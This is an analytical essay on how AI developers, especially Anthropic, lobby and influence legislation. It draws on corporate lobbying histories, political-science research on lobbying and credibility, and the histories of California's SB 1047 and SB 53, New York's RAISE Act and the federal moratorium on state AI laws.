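In 1976, after a minor scandal, IBM adopted a code of conduct that prohibited all political contributions. The company lost $5 billion in 1992, dismissed its chief executive and hired an outsider, who kept the ban. According to Hart, IBM judged that its reputation for relatively unbiased expertise was worth more than anything donations could buy. One congressional aide called the company "a statesman".

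Intel took on a similar role after it came to dominate the market for microprocessors, the main chips in personal computers. In 2000 its chairman, Andrew Grove, broke with most high-technology executives by arguing that a larger role for government in internet privacy and taxation was inevitable and perhaps sensible. Intel also hired a former chief of staff of the Federal Communications Commission to work on broadband policy, although it sold neither broadband nor the equipment for it. Its executives readily said that this work served the company's interests, because people with broadband usually own personal computers.

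For a safety-focused developer, IBM is the nearest precedent for advising the government without taking sides in elections. IBM still sought broad influence. It had enough policy staff to cover almost any issue, and it exerted so much control over the main trade associations that one of them changed its image in 1994, partly to dispel the belief that IBM ran it. Lawmakers could trust IBM to be nonpartisan while knowing that it had its own interests.

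There is little evidence that the statesman role worked. IBM's managers believed that their lobbyists did better without donations, and at least one aide admired the company for it, but nobody has shown that any law came out differently as a result. IBM and Intel also took on the role when they were rich and secure. Hart says that Intel's position let it take a long and broad view of its interests. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for customers and have much less room to do the same.

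It is also hard to adopt the role of neutral adviser late. IBM set up its political operation just after the Watergate scandal, when companies had good reason to look clean, and Hart thinks this early choice constrained its later ones. He thinks IBM would probably have taken a different path if it had entered politics in the 1990s, as Microsoft, AOL and Cisco did. Whatever Anthropic gained from donating $40 million to a super PAC, the donations have probably prevented it from taking IBM's approach for some years, because opponents can cite the money each time the company offers neutral advice.

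### Google learns from Microsoft

Google's founders incorporated the company in 1998, a few months after the government sued Microsoft. It opened a Washington office in 2005, and by 2012 it was one of the country's biggest corporate lobbyists. The company also tried to sound more agreeable than Microsoft had. When federal officials closed an inquiry into Google's search engine in January 2013, its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the company had "always accepted that with success comes regulatory scrutiny", according to eWeek's *Google Dodges FTC Antitrust Charges, Will Change Business Practices*.

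The outcome of that inquiry seemed to show that the approach worked. Other websites had complained that Google favoured its own services, such as shopping, in its search results. The Federal Trade Commission (2013) reviewed over nine million pages and concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. DW's *Google antitrust probe closed* (2013) reported that all five commissioners voted to close this part of the investigation. Google promised to stop copying reviews and other data from competitors' sites. Fortune's *What Google's win means* (2013) predicted that the company would now avoid the kind of confrontation that had derailed AT&T, IBM and Microsoft.

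The prediction held for nearly eight years. In October 2020 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google began paying Apple for this kind of exclusivity in 2005, the same year it opened its Washington office. By 2021 it was paying phone makers, browser companies and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The trial judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally shut out competitors, "[l]ike Microsoft before it". A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google also held illegal monopolies in the tools that websites use to sell advertising.

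Courts have ruled against Google in both cases but so far have not made it sell any of its businesses. In September 2025, Mehta declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. His final judgment, in December 2025, requires Google to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies that plan to compete with search engines. Google has appealed the whole ruling, and the government has appealed to seek a ban on the payments. In the autumn, both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. OpenAI and Microsoft have filed briefs in the appeal.

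In the advertising case, Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026, to order Google to sell its advertising exchange (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She ordered Google to make its tools work with competitors' tools and to stop favouring itself in auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the penalties fall far short of the offences; his employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. Google has appealed in this case too.

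Judges, not Google's lobbyists, were responsible for the mild remedies, and judges have been just as reluctant in other cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three federal attempts to break up large technology companies failed. Google's political work more likely delayed action against the company, if it had any effect. The 2013 decision has a sound legal explanation, but an agency would give one whether or not lobbying had softened the decision. The decision also concerned how Google ranked results, so it did not clear the contracts that the government challenged in 2020.

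Google did learn from Microsoft to be careful about what employees put in writing, but it would have done better to ignore that lesson. According to the Department of Justice's brief, which cites Mehta's findings, Google trained employees "not to create 'bad' evidence" and destroyed internal messages for years after it had a legal duty to keep them. The brief uses this to portray Google as knowingly breaking the rules.

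### Intel settles

Intel offers a cleaner comparison with Microsoft because the government sued both companies within three weeks of each other. The Federal Trade Commission filed its case against Intel on June 8, 1998, alleging that the company had abused a monopoly in microprocessors. According to Shapiro (2002), an economist who was Intel's expert witness, the commission objected to Intel's treatment of three customers, Intergraph, Digital and Compaq, which had accused it of infringing their patents. Intel settled in March 1999 and accepted limits on when it could withhold technical information from its customers.

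MicroDesign Resources' *Intel Dodges Bullet* (1999) explains why settling suited Intel. A trial and appeal would have taken at least a year or two, and a loss would have declared Intel a monopolist and opened the way for suits by competitors and customers. Microsoft fought its case and received such a ruling. Axios' *The Microsoft case's long shadow over Google* contrasts Microsoft's combativeness, which pushed its case towards a harsher judgment, with Intel's habit of finding ways to settle.

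Temperament was only part of the difference. The commission's case concerned a narrow practice that Intel could give up with little harm to its business, whereas the Justice Department was challenging the way Microsoft sold its main product. Even if Microsoft had been more polite, it would still have had to decide whether to remove its browser from Windows.

Intel's good record did not last either. *Playing by the rules* (Yoffie and Kwak, 2001) presented Intel to readers of the Harvard Business Review as a company that knew how to avoid antitrust litigation. In 2009 the state of New York sued Intel, alleging that it had paid computer makers billions of dollars for exclusive or nearly exclusive deals and had threatened those that bought elsewhere. According to the complaint, the trouble began in 2001, when a competitor, AMD, started selling chips that many customers preferred. The Federal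 Trade Commission brought its own case, which two lawyers quoted in *Product Design in Platform Markets* thought "most resembled" the government's litigation with Microsoft. Intel settled that case as well. Its good relations with officials did not protect it once it faced a serious competitor.

### What lobbying histories can prove

Hart doesn't claim that his cases yield a theory that can predict what will happen to any one company. He sees no sign that political work made Intel or AOL dominant, and suspects instead that the same broad-minded managers produced success in both politics and business. He has a hunch that political skill helps a dominant company blunt threats and so stay dominant, but IBM collapsed in the early 1990s, when its Washington operation was at its largest.

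Every company in the comparison also succeeded. Hart's study includes no firm that courted Congress early and then went bankrupt, and none that ignored Washington and never had trouble. All five companies attracted the attention of antitrust officials, so the study cannot show whether an early start keeps officials away. Testing that would require a comparison with similar firms that officials left alone.

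Lobbying can also look harmful because IBM, Intel and AOL, like Microsoft, built up their political operations when they were already in danger. It is just as easy to give lobbying too much credit. Microsoft's troubles eased after it started spending, but troubles often ease with time whatever a company does.

Even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Google lost two monopoly cases despite its large, experienced Washington operation, so political presence does not guarantee protection from prosecution. Cisco entered politics without facing a threat to its existence, so a company does not need a crisis to start. The companies' treatment of competitors explains the Google, Intel and Microsoft cases better than their behavior in Washington does.

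None of these companies started as early as Anthropic, which began lobbying two years after its founding. Google took seven years to open a Washington office, Cisco fourteen, Intel eighteen and IBM more than sixty. They were late largely because their executives weren't paying attention, an explanation that does not fit the current AI companies. Anthropic's founders were thinking about government from the start, and Safe Superintelligence appears to keep its distance on purpose.

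A company that keeps its distance from politics does give up one benefit that these histories document well. After the fight over Japanese chips, Intel's senior managers found that having just one person in Washington was "incredibly useful", and Hart reports that a political staff generally made executives quicker to notice both dangers and opportunities. A company can employ one person to listen there at very little cost and without committing itself to any position.

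## How contact with lawmakers changes the text of a law

Intel's managers valued having one person in Washington to listen, but a company that wants to change a law also needs that person to provide information and draft text. A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to eighteen permanent staff to follow every subject on which Congress legislates, and few of them know how developers train an AI model or test whether it could help someone make a weapon. A developer's lobbyist can explain both in an afternoon, share test results, and offer a page of bill text with definitions. If the staff use some of that page, the company's wording can become law without any legislator changing sides.

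### Help for people who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) built a theory around that kind of help. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which earlier theories didn't explain. Those theories mostly described lobbying either as trading campaign money for votes or as persuading wavering legislators with information. The trade account also implies implausibly low prices. One careful study of farm bills found that farm groups moved votes with about $180 in extra contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

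"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mainly give sympathetic legislators free labour. Its model starts from the fact that members of Congress have to work on an issue to affect it, but have too little time and staff and care about several issues to different degrees. A lobbyist concentrates on a few. In the model, a legislator divides the office's effort between one issue, such as AI, and everything else. The lobbyist's help lets the office get more done with the same effort, but doesn't change what the legislator wants.

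Suppose an office has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes an AI speech that the member had already planned to give, which saves the staff 10 hours. The office spreads the saved time in the same proportions as before, so AI gains 2 hours and other issues gain 8. An office that already spends 60 hours on AI would put 6 of the 10 saved hours into AI. A lobbyist with limited time therefore gains the most by helping the strongest supporters.

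Most help requires more work from the office than a finished speech does. A lobbyist can suggest an amendment, but only a legislator can introduce it, and the staff have to check the wording and win over colleagues. Hall and Deardorff compare this with a matching grant, in which the donor adds money in proportion to what the recipient spends. If the lobbyist adds an hour of useful work to every hour the office puts in, the original 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of progress. Each hour the staff spend on AI also achieves more than before, so they may drop a lower priority to spend more time on it.

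If this theory is right, lobbyists should ignore opponents, because they cannot take staff time away from an unfriendly office. They should seldom lobby undecided members, who might waste the help, and should favour committee chairs and party leaders, whose time achieves more. Groups with no campaign money should still get access if their research is good, and many do. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

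If they are right, an AI developer that talks to officials helps its existing supporters get more done and gains a say in how they write their bills, but wins over few new supporters. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, wanted a law on frontier models before Anthropic took a position on one. Academics and campaign groups can also help a legislator like Wiener with the work, and several did. A developer is hard to replace only where it knows something they don't, such as what an unreleased model did in testing or what it would cost to comply with a particular clause.

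### The advantage of existing rules

Even a legislator with plenty of help usually fails to change the law. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 about 98 federal issues, then followed each issue for about four years. To avoid studying only famous issues, they sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to rates for clinical social workers treating patients in nursing facilities.

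Policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed after four years, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

Baumgartner and colleagues sorted the participants into 214 "sides" whose members wanted the same outcome. Of the issues they could compare, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52%, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Across eight kinds of resource the figure ranged from 45% to 56%, which they could not distinguish from chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

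Money mattered somewhat more when each side's resources were measured against its opponents' and other influences were taken into account. The analysis compared the estimated chance of success within two years for sides at the 20th percentile of relative resources with that for sides at the 80th.

| Side | Low resources | High resources | Administration not opposed | Administration opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
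| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

Poorly resourced defenders of existing policy were more than twice as likely to succeed as well-resourced challengers. After four years, resources no longer made a detectable difference to challengers' success, so money may have sped up some changes without making them more likely in the end.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the weak effect of money mostly to competition, since a rich side attracts rich opponents. They found a large imbalance of resources on only 19 of the 98 issues they studied. Challengers of existing policy had the advantage on 12 of these and won 5, while defenders had it on 7 and won 6. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side. This does not make the system fair, because existing policy already contains what powerful groups won earlier. Using the same 98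 issues, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) found in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* that businesses were much more likely than other groups to get their way when nobody opposed them, which was rare, and less likely than citizen groups when somebody did.

Access is therefore less useful to a company that wants new rules than to one that is content without them. Anthropic needs both houses of Congress and the president to agree, while a rival that prefers current law needs only one of them to refuse, or a committee chair to take no action on the bill. The administration's position matters more than either company's budget. Policy changed significantly within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration actively defended existing policy.

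Once a law has passed, those who want to repeal or override it become the challengers, and its supporters can defend it more easily. This is a good argument for passing modest laws early, though a president who wants to override them removes much of the advantage.

The evidence comes from the federal government about 25 years ago, and it covers whether policy changed far better than how the policy was worded. If a company rewrote one definition in a bill already certain to pass, these figures would barely reflect it. Contact with officials could easily affect a bill's wording more than its chance of passing.

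### Comments on agency rules

Researchers can study wording more closely in rulemaking, where a government agency fills in the details of a law. US agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and must consider them before issuing the final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

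Earlier studies had found little sign of this bias, and later ones have qualified that finding of bias. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of economically important rules, found that agencies made some change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it responded more to better comments.

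Regulated firms may simply write more of the comments that agencies can use. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, they found that firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, the kind an agency must answer if it wants its rule to survive in court, and also dominated the informal meetings with officials.

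*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After discarding short and duplicate submissions, it used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses were the largest group of commenters. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of the businesses.

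Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence through public comments alone. The finding is useful but narrow. They counted citations, so a developer that described its own unpublished test results would seem to have offered little evidence, even though officials might value those results more than anything else in the file. They could not measure whether the comments affected rules, because many of the proposals never led to a rule. They also examined only public comments, and a company with good contacts can present its best evidence in a meeting instead.

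Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies mentioned a comment, about two-thirds of the time they made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. A company that measures its influence by how often officials refer to its submissions will overestimate it.

### Writing rules before anyone knows enough

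A company that enters politics early can work on a law's text while it is still easy to change, but nobody yet knows what the text should contain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. Cars are a standard example. A city could have planned around them cheaply in 1900, when few people could imagine traffic jams or smog, but now it would have to be rebuilt.

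SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than a set amount of computing power to train. In September 2024, while the governor was considering the bill, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it did more computing each time it answered a question. The bill's training thresholds did not cover that computing, so the measure of power that legislators had sensibly chosen in the spring was already less complete by the autumn.

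Supporters of waiting can cite cases like this, but delay also creates reasons to oppose new rules, because companies build products, hire lobbyists and sign contracts around the existing ones. Waiting for better evidence also suits anyone who prefers the status quo. Tran and colleagues suspect that some industry calls for "evidence-based" policy serve as a delaying tactic, given how little evidence businesses cite in their own comments.

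Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. Disclosure rules fit that advice well because they are easy to tighten and produce information that legislators need for the next law. A licensing agency or a fixed technical standard is harder to undo. His advice supports entering politics early, but with limited aims and a willingness to change position.

A company that engages lawmakers early also risks arguing for the wrong thing. In 2024 Anthropic thought it was too soon for a state to prescribe safety practices while researchers were still inventing them. Two years later it asked Congress for mandatory independent testing. Its public record is consistent with either learning from evidence or resisting strict rules until they became likely anyway.

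### Anthropic and California's first bill

Anthropic and OpenAI differed on most of the important US measures of 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Asked for changes in July, cautiously favourable in August | Opposed | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Congress (2025) | Opposed | Had asked the White House for relief from state rules | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
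| SB 53, California (2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | The governor signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | No official position in June, supported the final version in December | Supported the final version | The governor signed it after negotiating changes |

Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed to take proper precautions against catastrophe. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. On July 23, Anthropic wrote to the Assembly committee about to consider the bill and offered its support if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe, taking the quality of their safety plans into account, rather than police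 those plans beforehand. It also asked legislators to drop the bill's proposal for a new state agency for frontier models.

In mid-August the committee removed the agency. It also barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent, and replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". Wiener said he had accepted reasonable amendments from Anthropic, though not everything it asked for. This is the clearest known case of Anthropic changing a bill's text, because the request, the new wording and the sponsor's acknowledgement are all public.

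On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill the same week, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that frontier safety was a federal matter. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm.

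People still disagree about whether Anthropic opposed SB 1047. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that it "publicly opposed" the bill. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, calls it the only major company in the industry that did not reject the bill outright. Lansing's description fits Anthropic's July letter, and Leicht's fits its August letter.

Supporters of a strict law have reason to complain that the bill had passed one chamber almost unanimously before Anthropic intervened, and that the company then obtained weaker enforcement in return for a hedged letter that did not persuade the governor. A defender would reply that Newsom was more likely to sign the milder version, and that nobody should expect a company with reservations about a law to endorse it fully. Anthropic demonstrably influenced the text, but because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can know what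 the amendments would have done in practice.

Hall and Deardorff's theory explains only part of this episode. Anthropic did supply analysis and wording, but it was bargaining with its public support rather than helping an ally achieve a shared aim. When opponents say a bill will destroy an industry, the sponsor has good reason to want support from a company in that industry. Leicht calls this "industry cover", and it mattered more to Wiener than staff time.

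### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic opposed the provision. Amodei (2025) explains in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI rules in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government.

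On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, though it had come fairly close to passing. Its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to strike it only after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, had collapsed. Anthropic was one of many opponents. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups had written against the provision, and the governors probably mattered more to Republican senators than Anthropic did.

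This time Anthropic was defending the existing arrangement, under which states may legislate, and Baumgartner's figures suggest that defending an arrangement is easier than changing it. Its opposition may have helped slightly by showing that the industry was divided. The result is weak evidence of the company's influence, because many others wanted the same outcome and could offer lawmakers more votes.

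### SB 53 and the value of an endorsement

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those ideas. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their precautions and report serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions. Before the bill passed, legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, days before the final votes, and Newsom signed it on September 29, a year after the veto.

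Anthropic's most specific claim about the text is Amodei's statement that the company proposed an early version of the exemption for firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, in order to protect start-ups. Critics say that such laws favour established companies anyway. The exemption also covers Safe Superintelligence, a safety-focused developer that sells nothing, so the company would not have to publish a safety framework however powerful a model it trained. The drafters were probably thinking of small firms with small models.

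OpenAI also asked for changes, though it did not endorse the bill. In August its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements. The final law lets the state accept some federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own, and OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmony with federal rules. A company can evidently get some of what it wants without publicly supporting a bill, although other firms had asked for similar things.

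Leicht doubts that Anthropic's endorsement was decisive. He calls SB 53's success "somewhat politically overdetermined either way", meaning that other causes were enough for it to pass. The history mostly supports him. Governor Newsom had promised to return to the subject, his own experts had recommended the bill's contents, and Wiener had removed what Newsom's allies in the industry disliked most. But trade groups still opposed the bill, Newsom had already vetoed a similar one, and no other leading developer had publicly endorsed this one.

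Suppose, using invented numbers, that SB 53 had an 85% chance of becoming law without Anthropic's endorsement and a 90% chance with it. The endorsement then added 5 percentage points. Assuming that an endorsement never sinks a bill, out of every 90 cases in which the endorsed bill passes, it would have passed anyway in 85. So if the bill passes, the chance that the endorsement made the difference is 5 in 90, or about 6%. If the same endorsement had raised a doubtful bill's chance from 40% to 55%, it would have added 15 points, and the chance that it was decisive if the bill passed would be about 27%.

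The same arithmetic applies to concessions. Suppose a law in its original form is worth 100 units of safety and has an 85% chance of passing, which gives it an expected value of 85. A company asks for changes that cut its worth to 90 and then endorses it, which raises the chance of passing to 90%. The expected value is now 0.9 × 90, or 81, so the company has made things slightly worse while appearing to help. On a bill this likely to pass, an endorsement justifies weakening the text by no more than about 6%. On the doubtful bill, it would justify weakening the text by up to 27%.

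By this reasoning, the amendments Anthropic asked for in exchange for supporting SB 1047 might have been reasonable, if Newsom was undecided and the amendments improved the odds that he would sign. Similar demands on SB 53 would have been hard to defend. We cannot settle either case by calculation, because nobody knows the true probabilities, and people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about how much harm a weaker clause does. Anthropic is itself cautious about its influence in the document it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public. Lansing quotes its warning to investors that there is "no assurance that policymakers will adopt the approaches we support".

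### New York and Illinois

Anthropic says it advocated for New York's RAISE Act, but the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 without Anthropic's support. Anthropic's Jack Clark said at the time that the company had no official position, and he criticised the bill as too broad and said it could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the negotiated version when she signed it in December.

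If Anthropic had a large effect in New York, it probably came through California. Legislators and governors copy one another because a text that has already survived industry lobbying in one state is safer to sign. A company's contributions to the first law can therefore spread to later ones without further effort. Like California's law, New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Copying can also weaken a law, as when Hochul replaced a stricter New York text with California's milder approach.

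Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also called for independent evaluation, but no public record shows which clauses of the Illinois law, if any, came from the company. The audits do not begin until 2028, and Congress could suspend the requirement before then if it passes a broad enough preemption law in 2027.

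## How much lawmakers believe a company that warns about its own product

Legislators have a harder time checking a company's warning than its draft bill. They can use the bill without trusting the company, because their staff can read and change every line. In 2023 Anthropic told Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Few members could test that claim, so most had to decide how much to believe the company.

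The people giving these warnings had mixed motives, as they sometimes admit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. A legislator cannot tell whether safety or profit motivates a particular warning.

### When words cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender who speaks to a less informed receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver knows which way the sender leans and allows for it. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

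In a simple version of the model, a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger deserves, and the company always wants them 10 points stricter. The company can then credibly send only two messages, "low" for dangers up to 30 and "high" for dangers above that. The legislator responds to "low" with rules of strictness 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 30, the company would like rules of 40, which is equally far from both responses, so it prefers to say "low" below that point and "high" above it. If the company wanted rules 25 or more points stricter, its messages would carry no information.

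By the same arithmetic, a company that wants rules 10 points looser sends the "high" message only when the danger is above 70, so legislators learn much more from a warning when the company is known to dislike regulation.

A warning is more informative when sending it costs money. In 1992 the economists Jan Potters and Frans van Winden modelled a lobby that must pay to send its message. For example, a lobby might gain $5 million from a rule if the danger were real and $1 million if it were not. If lobbying costs $2 million, the lobby pays only when the danger is real, so the legislator can believe it. This works only because the lobby gains more when the warning is true. A company that would earn $50 million from the rule in either case would pay in either case. Anthropic's $40 million in super PAC donations is therefore ambiguous evidence of sincerity, since a company that feared the danger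 and one that only sought commercial advantage might both have spent it.

Rasmusen (1993) adds that politicians can investigate an issue themselves. In his model, lobbying is most useful to society when investigation is expensive, the politician is surer of what voters think, and the issue is less important. Investigating frontier AI is expensive, but the issue is important, so the model gives officials a reason to test AI systems themselves as well as judge whether executives are sincere.

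### One legislator and three warnings

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that some AI risk is serious. Out of 1,000 risks like it, 300 would be serious and 700 would not. An adviser with nothing to gain, such as a university scientist, warns of 90% of the serious risks and mistakenly warns of 10% of the others. That makes 270 correct warnings and 70 false alarms, so a warning from this adviser has a 270 in 340 chance of being correct, or about 79%.

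A legislator would react differently to the same words from a company depending on what the company seems to gain or lose by saying them. All the numbers are invented.

| Who warns | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Company that would profit from the rule | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
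| Company that visibly loses by warning | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

The legislator assumes that a company that profits from warnings will warn about almost every serious risk, but also about 60% of harmless ones. It doesn't warn about every harmless risk because alarm can also scare customers away. Its warning still raises the legislator's belief that the risk is serious from 30% to 40%.

The company that loses by warning stays quiet about some real dangers, so it catches 80% of them rather than 90%. It also raises more false alarms than the scientist does. People who make sacrifices for their convictions can still be mistaken, and they may gain something the legislator has not noticed, such as recruits who admire them.

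These percentages describe the legislator's opinion of whoever gives the warning, and that opinion may be wrong. The example also assumes that the legislator started at 30% and can't check anything in the warning. A legislator who started at 5% would reach only 32% after the scientist's warning and 8% after the profiting company's. Repeating the warning would not help the company much, because its motive would be the same each time.

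Much of the argument about Anthropic's credibility is over which row the company belongs in. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who accuses it of seeking regulatory capture, would put it in the second row, while Amodei would put it in the third.

### Leicht's case for choosing one role

In December 2025 Leicht argued that Anthropic was trying to be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade at once, and that each role was damaging the others. Critics had just attacked the company over its support for SB 53, Jack Clark's plan to use transparency about AI systems to win further policies, and a report on cyber espionage carried out with its coding tool.

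Leicht assumes that Anthropic must keep building frontier models, since a company that falls behind drops out of the conversation. Many people who want AI rules are counting on a "warning shot", a small disaster or near miss that prompts governments to act. But somebody has to recognise the near miss, or trace an attack to AI afterwards, which is difficult. Anthropic is one of the very few organisations that can do this, because frontier developers can see how people use their models, including models they never release. They also have some commercial reason not to raise false alarms, so a warning from one of them ought to count.

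Leicht argues that a company's political advocacy weakens its warnings about its own product. If opponents reject a law mainly because they doubt the danger, they will distrust the findings of any company that campaigns for the law. The company is then tempted to compensate by publishing more frightening findings, which increases the distrust. He thinks this happens whether or not the company exaggerates.

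Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration adds a partisan stigma to its findings and makes it a less effective advocate. Leicht doesn't think the company can avoid this by being neutral in its research and combative in Congress, because people in a polarised fight distrust anyone who presents themselves differently to different audiences. He tentatively concludes that Anthropic should do less politics and protect its standing as a source of information. Other groups can lobby, and he expects AI laws to pass increasingly as partisan victories, which leaves little room for a "slightly more thoughtful tech company".

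Leicht says that anyone who sincerely thinks a technology is dangerous will expect more information to help the case for regulating it, so the company could expect this without scaremongering. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general form of this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence, on average, to move the other closer to their own view.

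Suppose a company is 80% sure that a risk is serious, a legislator is 30% sure, and a test is as reliable as the scientist in the example. The company expects the test to leave the legislator about 60% sure on average, while a sceptic who is only 5% sure expects it to leave the legislator about 15% sure. Both should want the test, because each expects it to move the legislator toward their own view. A company's enthusiasm for disclosure is therefore not evidence of a plot, and a sceptic's opposition to disclosure is harder to explain.

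Leicht's argument is weakest in assuming that the company still has much neutrality to protect. He partly concedes that it doesn't, writing that in the next few years a change of course would bring little benefit because "no one believes you anyways". His advice would take a long time to work, while Anthropic says it expects transformative AI within very few years. If the company is right, it would regain its reputation too late for it to help.

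Anthropic did not take the advice. It gave money to the super PAC and sent Congress a draft bill, so nobody knows how a quieter Anthropic would have fared. One piece of evidence against the advice is Amodei's statement that Claude Mythos Preview made many policymakers more willing to act in the first half of 2026, while the company was deep in political fights. Amodei is not a neutral source, but if he is right, findings with visible consequences can persuade lawmakers even when they come from a partisan company. The theory of cheap talk would predict this, since it covers only claims that the listener cannot verify.

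### What silence gives away

If a company never mentions danger, whatever it finds, the legislator's belief that there is danger stays at 30%. That may be the right policy for a company with nothing to report. But if a company that has regularly warned of danger goes quiet, the legislator may take its silence as good news. In the example, the legislator's belief falls to 10% when the company that loses by warning says nothing. A company that withdraws from politics therefore has to keep publishing what it learns, as Leicht recommends, or its withdrawal will mislead people.

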